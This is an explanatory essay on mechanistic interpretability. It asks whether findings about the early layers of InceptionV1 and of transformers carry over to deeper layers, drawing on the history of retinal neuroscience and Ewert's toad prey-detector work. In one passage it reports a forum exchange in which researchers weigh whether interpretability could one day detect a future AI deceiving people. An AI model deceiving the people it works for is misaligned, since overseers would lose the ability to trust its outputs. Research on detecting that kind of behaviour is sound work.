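# Does understanding a neural network's early layers help explain its deeper ones? The case of the retina

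## Layers, circuits and the retina: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which researchers try to work out how a neural network turns inputs into outputs by studying its weights and internal activity. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what they are for. Researchers have often begun with the layers nearest the input. The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye where visual processing begins, is a well-studied counterpart to those layers in neuroscience.

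### Layers in an image classifier

A neural network is made of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common function is the rectifier, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a set of units that do this at the same step, taking their inputs from earlier steps and passing their outputs to later ones.

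Interpretability researchers have examined the individual neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, more closely than those of any other network. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet. It takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a score for each of 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. The first layer has 64 filters, each a set of weights for a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. The network applies each filter across the image in steps of two pixels, producing a 112 by 112 grid of results. Interpretability researchers usually count one filter, with all its positions, as one neuron.

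Two more similar layers follow, then nine "Inception modules", each two layers deep and each combining filters of several sizes side by side. A last layer turns the result into category scores. In total, the network has 22 layers with weights. Pooling steps between some of the layers shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. By the last module, the grid is 7 by 7, but the number of neurons has grown from 64 to 1,024.

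The patch of image that can affect a neuron grows with depth. A neuron in the first layer depends on a square 7 pixels wide. The pooling step that follows spans three neighbouring positions, spaced two pixels apart, which widens the square to 11 pixels. The next 3-by-3 filters span three pooled positions, spaced four pixels apart, which widens it to 19. The category scores at the end depend on the whole photograph.

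An early layer is a few processing steps from the input, and a deeper layer is many steps from it. These terms describe only position, and an early layer's position doesn't show whether it does something complicated. No fixed border separates early layers from deeper ones. In *Zoom In*, an essay that set out a programme for studying networks one neuron and one connection at a time, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call the module mixed3b "early" and mixed4c "mid-late". In the 22-layer count, mixed3b ends at layer 7 and mixed4c at layer 13.

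### Layers in a language model

Most current language models are transformers. GPT-3, for example, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers of the same form, one after another. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a score for every token that might come next.

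In InceptionV1 each layer's output replaces the numbers that came before. A transformer layer adds its output to them instead. The running total at each position is the residual stream. If h₀ stands for the embedding, and a and m for the outputs of a layer's attention and MLP parts, then after two layers the stream is

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

and so on up the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers exchange information through it. In their vocabulary a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights and "writes" to it by adding a result. Whatever a layer has written stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Layer 80 can therefore use what layer 3 wrote, although 76 other layers lie between them.

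For example, suppose the text so far is A B C A B, and the model has to predict the next token. In an early layer, an attention head (one of several working in parallel) records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C now holds the information "preceded by B". A head in a later layer, working at the second B, needs this record to find the position of C and raise C's score.

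Depth is therefore a looser measure of prior computation in a transformer than in InceptionV1. In InceptionV1, anything a deep layer uses must have passed through every layer before it. In a transformer, what a deep layer reads may have gone through many steps of computation or hardly any, since the original embedding is still part of the sum. A transformer's deeper layers also need to be divided into middle layers, such as layer 48 of GPT-3, which are far from both ends, and final layers, such as layer 95, which come right before the model's prediction.

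### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation itself, that a network represents. For instance, some neurons in mixed3b respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation, so a curve at a particular orientation is a feature of that layer. A feature can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons' activity. Directions matter especially in the residual stream, because no single number there has a special status. One could rotate the stream's whole coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

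The field has no agreed formal definition of the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses a fairly strict one, in which activity along the direction must both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal role in what the model does with that concept.

A circuit is a set of features, or nerve cells, and the connections by which some compute others. For example, a neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by combining features for wheels at the bottom of its patch with features for windows at the top.

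Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 55 of the module mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that such neurons complicate the study of circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which researchers can't consider one at a time.

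A leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity. For example, two neurons can represent three features. The activity of the two neurons is a point in a plane, and each feature has a direction in that plane, 120 degrees from the other two. A feature's reading is how far the point lies along its direction. If one feature is active with strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, which a rectifier turns into zeros. If two features are active with equal strength 1, each has a reading of 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. If all three are active with equal strength, they cancel out.

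So the scheme works when few features are active at once, and larger networks have much more room for it. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. In InceptionV1, the layer after the car detector in mixed4c has no dedicated car neuron. The car signal goes to a number of neurons that respond mainly to dogs, which does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

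If features do overlap like this, researchers need a way to separate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate model that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and, in the standard version, the total activity of the dictionary directions, so that most of them stay at zero for any given input. Suppose a layer's activity at one token is a list of 1,000 numbers. An SAE eight times as wide has a dictionary of 8,000 directions, and one common variant keeps only the strongest few for each token, typically between 32 and 150. If one of these directions is active almost only on words beginning with "e", it is a candidate feature. The reconstruction is never exact, and a standard SAE covers only one place in the network.

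### What counts as an explanation

A label for a network component, such as "words beginning with e", is a guess until someone tests it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that a description of a component can cover what activates it or what its activity leads to, and preferably covers both. They then ask whether the description makes good predictions about the network.

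Some of those predictions concern activity. If a neuron represents the colour blue, it should be strongly active at the word "blue" in untested sentences and close to zero elsewhere. Others concern interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside the network. A standard intervention is to run a language model on "the capital of France is" while replacing part of its internal activity with activity recorded during "the capital of Italy is". If that part carries the identity of the country, the answer should shift from Paris towards Rome. Olah and colleagues argue that someone who understands a circuit should also be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights.

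This standard includes intervention because its other half is easy to satisfy by accident. Researchers often interpret a neuron or direction by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

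Circuits can also be tested for necessity and sufficiency. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network supplies only neutral or irrelevant activity. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, since removing it may change nothing if a second pathway does the same job.

An explanation in this sense is a description that predicts both activity and the effects of interventions. An incomplete description still counts if it specifies which behaviour and which inputs it covers.

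### The retina

The vertebrate retina contains five classes of nerve cell. Photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals. Rods are the photoreceptors used in dim light, and cones are used in brighter light and for colour. Photoreceptors pass their signals to bipolar cells, which pass theirs to retinal ganglion cells, the retina's output layer. The shortest route from light to the output therefore crosses only two sets of junctions, or synapses.

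The remaining two classes carry signals sideways. Horizontal cells sit at the junction between photoreceptors and bipolar cells, and inhibit both. Amacrine cells sit at the next junction, where they exchange signals with bipolar cells and mostly inhibit ganglion cells. Cells are also electrically coupled within each class and between some classes, so the retina doesn't simply relay signals from one layer to the next. Bipolar cells come in two kinds, because the synapse from the photoreceptor either inverts the sign of the signal or preserves it. ON cells respond when the light increases, and OFF cells when it decreases.

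Anatomists also divide the retina into layers, but these are sheets of tissue, three of cell bodies separated by two of synapses. The sheets do not correspond neatly to processing steps, because the middle one contains the cell bodies of horizontal, bipolar and amacrine cells.

Each ganglion cell sends one long fibre, its axon, out of the eye, and together these fibres form the optic nerve. *Mitochondrial Retinopathies*, a medical review, reports that a human retina has about 100 million rods and 3 million cones but only about 1.2 million ganglion cells, or more than 80 receptors for every fibre. The ratio varies widely across the retina. In the centre of gaze there are about as many fibres as cones, while towards the edge as many as 200 rods may feed a single fibre, which reduces sharpness but increases sensitivity to faint light.

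The five classes divide into types, which differ in shape and connections. Gollisch and Meister, in *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed* (2010), a review of retinal computation, counted at least 50 types in all, with about 15 types of ganglion cell in mammals. *The Interplay between Neurotransmitters and Calcium Dynamics in Retinal Synapses during Development* puts the number of ganglion-cell types as high as 45. Each type covers the whole visual field, so the optic nerve carries many processed versions of the same scene at once.

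The receptive field of a cell is the region and pattern of input to which it responds. The term also applies to artificial networks, where the receptive field of a first-layer neuron in InceptionV1 is its 7-by-7 patch along with the pattern of its weights. Many ganglion cells have a centre-surround receptive field, in which light in a small central disc excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way round. If the two effects are equally strong, they cancel when the whole field is evenly lit, while a bright spot that fills only the centre produces a strong response. Such a cell signals local contrast, and a population of them sharpens the image.

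Researchers tend to start with the part of a visual system or network nearest the input because it is the easiest to study, and they hope that what they learn there will help with the deeper parts. In vision, they started with the retina and misjudged it, and textbooks long described it as little more than a filter that sharpens the image. That mistake raises the question of how much an understanding of early layers helps to explain deeper ones.

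## Four meanings of "generalize", and the argument from early layers

Someone who expects results on early layers to "generalize" to deeper ones could mean any of four things: that the same tools will work there, that the same findings will hold there, that the deeper features are combinations of the early ones, or just that the early success is an encouraging sign. Evidence for one of these often doesn't support the others.

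### Four claims

Transfer of methods is the claim that tools which work on early layers also work on deeper ones. Olah and colleagues ran seven tests on the curve detectors in mixed3b. They generated images that excite a neuron as much as possible, collected photographs that excite it, and tested it on artificial curves. They rotated photographs to see whether the response shifted to the neuron for the next orientation. They also worked out from the incoming weights how the neuron detects curves, checked which later neurons use its output, and rebuilt the detector with weights set by hand.

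The claim would gain support if these tests worked equally well on deep neurons. The result is mixed for Olah and colleagues' deep example, a neuron that responds to dog heads at any angle. Artificial test images require a 3D model of a dog, and some of the tests take much more effort, but those based on weights remain easy. The claim would be clearly refuted if the tests contradicted one another in a deep layer, for instance if a neuron responded to photographs of dogs but removing it changed only the scores for cars.

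Transfer of findings is the claim that the kinds of features and circuits found early are also found deeper. One circuit that recurs combines detectors for different versions of the same thing, so that it responds to any of them. In InceptionV1's second layer, some neurons take input from pairs of edge detectors whose weights are opposite, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Much deeper, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then combines them in the same way.

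CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, is a counterexample. In a 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said its early layers were very similar to those of other vision models, but its late neurons were unlike anything his group had seen before. One of these late neurons responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and the words "lemon" and "banana", which makes it unlike any edge or curve detector.

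Compositional base is the claim that researchers can explain deeper features as combinations of earlier features they already understand. In a trivial sense every network like InceptionV1 satisfies it, because each neuron's activity is a function of the layer before. The claim is about explanation, and the difference shows up if one splits a neuron's input in two:

activity = rectifier(U + R)

Here U is the weighted sum from earlier features that researchers understand, and R is everything else. If U is 2 and R is 0.1, the understood features predict the neuron's activity almost exactly. If U is 2 and R is −3, they predict a strong response from a neuron that is silent. For the car detector in mixed4c, the claim would be confirmed if the wheel and window features alone predicted its activity on new photographs and the effect of deleting the wheel connections. If R regularly determined the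 outcome, the claim would be false for that neuron.

Evidence of tractability is the most modest of the four meanings, the claim that success on early layers makes success on deeper layers more likely. This is true only if early success is more likely when the deeper layers are understandable than when they aren't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the deeper layers are understandable. If early success had a 90% chance when they are and a 30% chance when they aren't, seeing it should raise that person's confidence to 75%. If the chances were 95% and 90%, it should rise only to about 51%. The second pair of numbers is a real possibility, because researchers choose early layers for being easy and might well succeed there either way. A track record over many networks could settle whether the claim holds, by showing whether success on deeper layers follows success on early layers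 more often than it follows failure on them.

Each claim can hold while the other three fail:

- Methods alone: a probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect one property in a layer's activity, might find a text's topic in a middle layer as reliably as it finds the current word in the first layer. But a topic is a different kind of feature from a word, and the probe gives no account of how the model gets from words to topics.
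- Findings alone: deep layers might be full of circuits that join several versions of a thing, while superposition hides them from tools that examine single neurons and their inputs remain mostly unexplained.
- Compositional base alone: a deep feature might be a short formula in terms of understood early ones, although it is new in kind and the image-based tests no longer work on it.
- Tractability alone: success in one system can raise hopes for another even if the two share no tools, features or parts.

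In the first three cases, success with the early layers also provides no evidence if those layers were so easy that success was guaranteed.

### Depth, inputs, models and size

All four claims concern depth within one network. An explanation can also fail to generalize in ways that have nothing to do with depth.

An explanation can fail on new inputs, even within the same layer of the same model. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God". Such a feature might turn out to activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to religion.

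A method that works across the layers of one model can also fail to do so in another. The logit lens applies a model's final conversion step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the next token the model would predict if the remaining layers were missing. A commenter on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 forum post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, reported that the logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 models of several sizes. On GPT-Neo, a similar family of models, it produced extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, though the problem was somewhat milder in the bigger versions. The same commenter had heard that probes recover good predictions from the middle layers of the large GPT-Neo models. If so, those layers contain the information in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

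Size is the easiest of these to confuse with depth, because larger models usually have more layers. In the 2021 interview, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (the trained numbers in a network). The largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. Astral Codex Ten reports that strategies which worked on artificially simple research models failed on real language models, but those models differed in size, so the failure doesn't show that depth was the obstacle. If a method fails on layer 48 of GPT-3, we can find out why by trying it on layer 2 of GPT-3 and on the late layers of a small model.

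Some of the best-known circuit work covers the full depth of a small model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small predicts the recipient's name at the end of a sentence. If John and Mary go shopping and John then hands over some milk, for example, the model predicts "Mary". They traced this to a circuit of 26 attention heads, spread over most of the model's 12 layers. Their tests supported this explanation but also pointed to gaps in it. They present the work as evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible, which is a claim about size. The work bears more directly on depth, since the circuit includes both early and late layers.

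### Early, simple, peripheral and well measured

Neurons in an early layer are not always simple, though the word "early" tends to suggest that they are. Mixed3b is an early layer of InceptionV1, the fifth if each module counts as one. Some of its neurons just detect colour contrast, but others crudely detect heads, or detect the boundaries of objects by combining changes in colour, texture and sharpness.

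Conversely, a neuron can be simple relative to the layer before it but very complicated relative to the image. The deep neuron that joins left-facing and right-facing dog heads performs a very simple operation, an "or" of two inputs, but each input is the result of many layers of processing.

A layer is peripheral if it is near the network's input or output, so a language model's last layer is peripheral but not early. Researchers can interpret much of what that layer writes because the next step turns it directly into scores for tokens, whose meaning they already know. The first layer has a similar advantage because its inputs are known words. Early layers may therefore be easier to study partly because they are next to something familiar, which middle layers are not.

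Early layers can be unusual in other ways too. In the comments under his post, Nanda suggested with medium confidence that the first MLP in GPT-2 is practically part of the embedding. He wrote that removing it, unlike removing other MLPs, ruins the model's performance. A researcher who treated that layer as typical would be misled.

"Well measured" is also a separate idea. In an animal, the parts of the visual system nearest the light are often the easiest to record from, so data on deeper parts tend to be poorer. In an artificial network, researchers can read every weight and activity exactly, and equally easily in every layer. If deep layers are harder to understand, missing measurements aren't the reason. But good measurement doesn't guarantee understanding, since neuroscientists recorded from the retina for decades before they recognised many of its computations.

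### The argument and its premises

The case for relying on early-layer results can be set out as follows:

1. Researchers understand the early layers.
2. Deeper features are combinations of earlier ones.
3. The same kinds of features occur throughout the network, and the same tools work throughout.

Therefore, early-layer results are a reliable base for understanding the deeper layers.

Premise 1 fails if the explanations hold only for the inputs researchers tried, or if the explanations leave out part of what the layers do. Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Their team sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families, but they planned whole articles on some neurons and spent only a few minutes on others.

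Premise 2, the compositional base, has to be true in the explanatory sense. Conway's Game of Life shows why the trivial sense isn't enough. The game is a grid of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its eight neighbours. The rule is simple, and together with the starting grid it determines every later state. Yet there is no obvious way to predict whether a given cell will be on a million steps after a random start without running the game.

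Trained networks are probably more orderly than that. They learn from a world full of repeated structures, such as trees and cars, and are likely to reflect some of this structure. Even in the Game of Life, knowing the recurring stable patterns makes prediction much easier. But small gaps in our explanations could still add up. If the explanation of each layer kept 95% of what matters, and the losses multiplied from layer to layer, about 60% would remain after ten layers and 36% after twenty. Losses might not multiply, since later layers could be insensitive to many of the errors. One way to find out is to rebuild part of the network from the explanation alone and measure how much worse it performs. Even if the drop is small, the missing part might do something rare but important.

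Premise 3 requires both findings and methods to transfer. CLIP's yellow neuron is a problem for the transfer of findings. The dog-head neuron is a milder problem for the transfer of methods. It required extra effort, and a method that takes much more effort per neuron may be useless on a layer with thousands of them.

Evidence of tractability is not among the premises. It is a weaker conclusion, which someone could accept after rejecting premises 2 and 3.

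*Zoom In* contains three claims that look similar to these premises: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect them into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. The third claim, which Olah and colleagues call universality, is about generalization across models. It could be true of every layer even if the early and deep layers of each network had nothing in common. Olah and colleagues described all three claims as deliberately speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology while the third was badly wrong.

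### Why Olah's team began with early vision

Olah's team gave two reasons in 2020 for starting with the early layers of InceptionV1. These layers were easy to study because they had relatively few neurons and their circuits were only a few layers deep, and they seemed the most likely to be the same in other networks. Both are good reasons to start there even if deeper layers turn out not to be similar. The team listed as an open question how far later features could be sorted into families in the same way.

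The second reason may even count against the argument. Olah's account of CLIP fits that reason well, since CLIP's early layers matched those of other models and its late layers didn't. But if early layers are alike because every vision model needs to detect edges and curves, whatever its task, they are a poor sample of the layers where the task makes a difference.

Olah has also defended studying small pieces in general. In the 2021 interview he said that it "gives us an epistemic foundation for thinking about interpretability". *Zoom In* had already used the phrase. He argued that neural networks are very easy to misunderstand, but that with a small enough piece researchers can establish objectively what is going on, to the point of writing the weights themselves. He also acknowledged that it is a struggle to get from such pieces to an understanding of large networks.

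A foundation in this sense is a set of cases where researchers can tell a correct explanation from a wrong one. These cases are useful for checking tools even if no deeper feature is made from the pieces being studied. The pieces need to be small, but they don't have to be early. Olah also hoped that recurring patterns might greatly simplify large models, and that researchers might find larger structures above the level of circuits, comparable to the tissues of a body. Those further hopes depend on something like premises 2 and 3.

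### The toad's prey detector

Nanda had worked on transformer circuits with Olah at Anthropic and was doing independent research by the time Filan (2023) interviewed him. His 2022 post introducing a video discussion of Wang and colleagues' paper led to an exchange about how much such results should raise anyone's confidence. An unnamed commenter thought this kind of work would go fine even if nobody could ever tell whether a future AI was deceiving people. Nanda replied that all the data so far was equally consistent with interpretability scaling up to detecting deception and with it working on easy problems but failing totally on hard ones. He still took the paper as evidence for the better outcome. If "equally consistent" means that the data was equally probable under both outcomes, this was a mistake by the rule for evidence of tractability given earlier. He may only have meant that the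 data ruled out neither.

The commenter answered that most of the increase in confidence should have come much earlier, from neuroscientists "working out things like the toad's prey-detection circuits". The commenter was referring to a 1987 paper by the biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert, who began studying toads in the early 1960s.

*Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises experiments in which Ewert moved black shapes around a toad at constant speed and counted how often it turned towards them. He started with a small square and lengthened it either along or across its direction of movement. Lengthening it along that direction made the toad treat it as prey, within limits, and lengthening it across that direction had the opposite effect. The same strip was therefore a "worm" when it moved lengthwise and an "antiworm" when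 it moved sideways, regardless of its direction of travel.

Ewert then looked for neurons with the same preference. No class of retinal ganglion cell had it. Their responses varied with size, movement and contrast, but didn't separate worms from antiworms as the toad did. He found the preference in T5.2 neurons, which are in the optic tectum, a midbrain region that receives signals from the retina. Signals from within the tectum excite these neurons, and signals from a neighbouring region, the pretectal thalamus, inhibit them. Roughly, the excitation grows with an object's length along its path and the inhibition with its extent across that path, so a worm excites the neuron strongly and an antiworm hardly at all.

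Recordings from freely moving toads supported this account. When a worm-like strip appeared, a T5.2 neuron fired a strong burst shortly before the toad turned. The same strip in the antiworm orientation produced one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. After Ewert destroyed the pretectal thalamus, neither the neuron nor the toad distinguished worms from antiworms. Electrically stimulating the tectal layer that contains these neurons triggered prey-catching with no prey present. The explanation thus predicts both activity and the effects of interventions, although stimulating a whole layer is much cruder than editing one weight.

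The toad is a weaker case for studying early layers first. One proposal, based on salamanders, was that each type of ganglion cell determines the responses of one type of tectal output cell. If so, understanding the retina would have explained most of the next stage. Recordings from toads count against this, because the output cells carry information about size, contrast and movement together. The prey detector is built from the retina's signals, which gives some support to a compositional base, but the retina contains no prey detector that researchers could have found first and then looked for in deeper layers. Ewert also measured the toad's behaviour first and then compared several stages of the visual system with it, rather than working upwards from a finished account of the retina.

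The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason to be cautious about extending the result to more complicated minds. In *Eliminate the Middletoad!* (1987), a commentary on Ewert's paper that the forum commenter also cited, he observed that the research on toads "depends critically on their stupidity". Toads keep striking at cardboard dummies indefinitely, and their standards for prey are crude. Ewert's model covered feeding and only touched on fleeing, fighting and reproduction. Toads do learn a little, since one that eats from an experimenter's hand can come to treat moving hands as prey. But a fixed response to a few measurable properties is close to the best case for this kind of research.

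So the commenter was right, within limits, that the toad should have raised confidence. It was good evidence that scientists can find the circuit behind a narrow behaviour in a network nobody designed. It was much weaker evidence about complicated behaviour, because Ewert could have succeeded just as well even if complicated behaviour were beyond explanation. The commenter made a similar distinction, doubting that detailed understanding "scale[s] to interpreting complicated world-modeling". They admitted they didn't know the details of Ewert's work and agreed with Nanda that the analogy between particular brains and particular networks is weak. They used the toad to make a general point about how often science finds something interesting in a large, mysterious network.

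The commenter also described what would change their mind. If ROME, a technique for editing a fact stored in one MLP layer, were extended to larger parts of a model, and researchers could understand the result mechanistically with work that grew more slowly than the number of examples to explain, that would be strong evidence for the detailed approach. Having to start from scratch on each new behaviour would count against the approach. The same test applies to the argument from early layers, because understanding those layers helps little if it doesn't make later explanations easier.

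The commenter expected the most useful methods to reveal abstract properties of a model without explaining in detail how the model computes them. Nanda has since moved closer to this view. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. Researchers can use a probe on a deep layer without explaining the layers before it.

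## How the retina came to be seen as a simple filter

The argument from early layers assumes that researchers understand those layers. By the 1970s, many vision researchers thought they understood the retina, at least in outline. Their account included equations and correctly predicted how cells would respond to stimuli not used to build it. But it was badly incomplete, and some of the evidence for that had been published before the equations.

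### Spots of light

Around 1940 the physiologist Haldan Keffer Hartline recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve while he shone a small spot of light on the retina. A fibre responded only if the spot fell within a limited area, which Hartline called its receptive field. Some fibres fired while the light was on, some fired when it went off, and others fired briefly at both changes. Researchers still call such cells ON, OFF and ON-OFF.

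In 1953 Horace Barlow and Stephen Kuffler each reported that light further from the centre of a cell's field also affected its firing. When Barlow lit the centre of a frog ON-OFF cell's field, the cell fired several impulses, but it fired far fewer if he also lit the extreme periphery. Kuffler found the same antagonism in the cat. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues noted in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) that not all of the frog's cells fit this pattern. In its OFF cells, the effects of light at the centre and periphery added together, and Barlow observed that the ON-OFF cells were extremely sensitive to movement. But the opposition between centre and surround became the core of the standard account.

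This opposition sharpens the image. Suppose the brightness along a row of receptors is 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, and each cell subtracts the average of its two neighbours from its own value. The result is 0 within the even stretches, −2 on the dark side of the edge and +2 on the bright side, so the output shows the edge but not the overall brightness.

It also saves capacity in the optic nerve, where fibres are scarce. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so sending each value separately would be mostly redundant. *The Neural Code of the Retina* (Meister and Berry, 1999) describes how theorists calculated the best filter for compressing natural images. In bright light, this filter has an inhibitory surround. In dim light, it loses the surround, because the signals are noisy and some redundancy protects them. The calculation matches the receptive fields that physiologists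 had measured at different light levels. Barlow and colleagues had already found in 1957 that ganglion cells lose their surrounds in dim light, so the theory explained a known result. Still, Meister and Berry considered it the only framework that derived the properties of ganglion cells from a simple principle.

### From spots to equations

In 1965 Robert Rodieck turned the centre-surround description into a model of the cat's ganglion cells. For an ON cell, he described the effect of a spot at distance x from the middle of the receptive field as the difference between two bell curves:

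B(x) = k_c exp(−x² / 2r_c²) − k_s exp(−x² / 2r_s²)

Here k_c and r_c are the height and width of a narrow excitatory centre, and k_s and r_s are those of a broad, shallow inhibitory surround. A brief flash raises the firing rate for a moment, then the rate dips below its resting level and recovers. The model treats any moving image as a collection of such flashes. It adds their effects to the resting rate and replaces negative totals with zero.

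Rodieck set the model's parameters using flashed spots. He and Jonathan Stone then compared its predictions with recorded responses to black and white bars, half a degree to five degrees wide, sweeping across the field. The predicted and recorded firing rates rose and fell together very closely, so the model generalized to at least these new inputs.

The linear-nonlinear model is a more general version of the same idea. Roska and Meister (2014), in *The Retina Dissects the Visual Scene into Distinct Features*, write it as

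r(t) = N( ∫∫ s(x, t′) F(x, t − t′) dx dt′ )

where r is the firing rate, s is the light intensity at each place and time, and F is a filter that gives the weight of each place and each delay. N is a fixed curve, usually S-shaped, because a cell can't fire at a negative rate or above some maximum. On a computer the integral becomes an ordinary sum. If s lists the brightness of every pixel over the last few frames, relative to the average, and w lists the weights, then

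r = N(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …)

The curve N can make the response nonlinear, but two stimuli with the same weighted sum still produce the same response. Roska and Meister call a cell that follows this model under most stimuli a "pixel sensor", because its firing rate represents the brightness of one blurred patch of the image.

To find the weights for a real cell, researchers show the retina random flicker, in which each pixel's brightness on each frame is an independent draw from a bell curve. They save the stretch of flicker that came before each spike and average all the stretches. Any stretch can be split into a part that lies along w and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along w affects the cell. The rest takes positive and negative values equally often whether the cell fires or not, so it averages out to zero. The part along w doesn't, because larger values produce more spikes.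 If the noise has a variance of 1 and w has length 1, the result is

average stimulus before a spike = c · w, with c = E[g N(g)] / E[N(g)]

where g is the weighted sum and E stands for an average over the noise. For example, take a cell with weight 0.8 on a centre pixel and −0.6 on a surround pixel, and let N be a rectifier. Then c is about 1.25, and the average comes out at 1.00 for the centre and −0.75 for the surround, which is the original filter at a different scale. To find N, researchers compute g for every moment of the recording and plot the firing rate against it.

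The method assumes that a single weighted sum drives the cell, but it produces a filter even when that assumption is false. A cell that responded equally to brightening and dimming would have an average close to zero, however strongly it responded. The average can also hide differences among the stimuli that make a cell fire. Meister and Berry showed five quite different stretches of flicker that each triggered a burst of about two spikes in the same salamander cell. They wrote that what such stretches had in common had yet to be determined.

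### The contrary evidence

Jerome Lettvin's group at MIT had doubted the value of testing the retina with small spots of light from the start. A spot has a shape, edge, size and contrast as well as a brightness, so an experimenter who only switches spots on and off can't tell which of these matters. The group warned that laws found with spots "may be true and yet, in a sense, be misleading".

Lettvin and colleagues therefore showed frogs a wide range of things, including objects a frog might eat or flee from. They placed an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across around the frog's eye, attached the objects to small magnets inside it and moved them with a large magnet outside, while recording from single fibres. They found four kinds of fibre, all barely affected by the general level of light. One kind kept firing as long as a sharp edge rested in its field. The other three responded to small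 convex objects, moving edges and dimming, respectively.

The fibres for convex objects became famous. Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reproduces a passage in which Lettvin's group admitted being tempted to call them "bug perceivers". Each fibre responds best when a small dark object enters its field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. It responds just as well when a picture of grass and flowers moves behind the object, but it does not respond to the picture alone.

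In 1964 Barlow, Richard Hill and William Levick described ganglion cells in the rabbit that fire when something moves across their receptive field in one direction and stay silent when it moves the other way. Movement across a tenth of the field can be enough to produce this difference. Many of these cells respond to both bright and dark objects, which a linear-nonlinear model cannot explain if its output rises with the weighted sum of its inputs. Exchanging bright for dark reverses the sign of that sum, so if a bright spot raises the firing rate, a dark spot in the same place should lower it.

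Barlow's group largely agreed with Lettvin's ideas but did "not feel happy with the names" that Lettvin's group gave its units. Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) quoted the remark half a century later.

In 1966, Christina Enroth-Cugell and John Robson tested whether cells in the cat's retina add up the light across their receptive fields. If half of a cell's receptive field is dark and half is light, swapping the halves doesn't change the total light, so a cell that simply adds up light shouldn't react. Some cells, which they called X cells, didn't react, but others, the Y cells, fired a strong burst at every swap. Y cells also respond to moving stripes much finer than their receptive fields, although the light and dark stripes should cancel out.

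### Thresholds before the sum

Later researchers explained Y cells by moving the threshold. In the subunit model, the receptive field consists of many small subunits, perhaps as many as 100. Each has a filter of its own, and its signal x passes through a threshold before the ganglion cell adds it to the others:

r = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0) + … + max(xₙ, 0)

A negative signal from one subunit contributes nothing, so it can't cancel a positive signal from another. In the linear-nonlinear model, by contrast, the signals cancel before the curve N acts on what is left. The subunits appear to be bipolar cells. In 1999 Meister and Berry called the subunits' identity uncertain, but by 2010 there was good evidence that bipolar cells match the subunits in size and that their synapses can pass on increases in signal while largely blocking decreases.

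What would the noise method make of such a cell? The threshold can be split into two terms:

max(x, 0) = x/2 + |x|/2

If x is 2, x/2 and |x|/2 are both 1 and add up to 2. If x is −2, they are −1 and 1 and add up to 0. A linear fit captures x/2 but none of |x|/2, because |x| has no correlation with x when each value of x is as likely as its negative.

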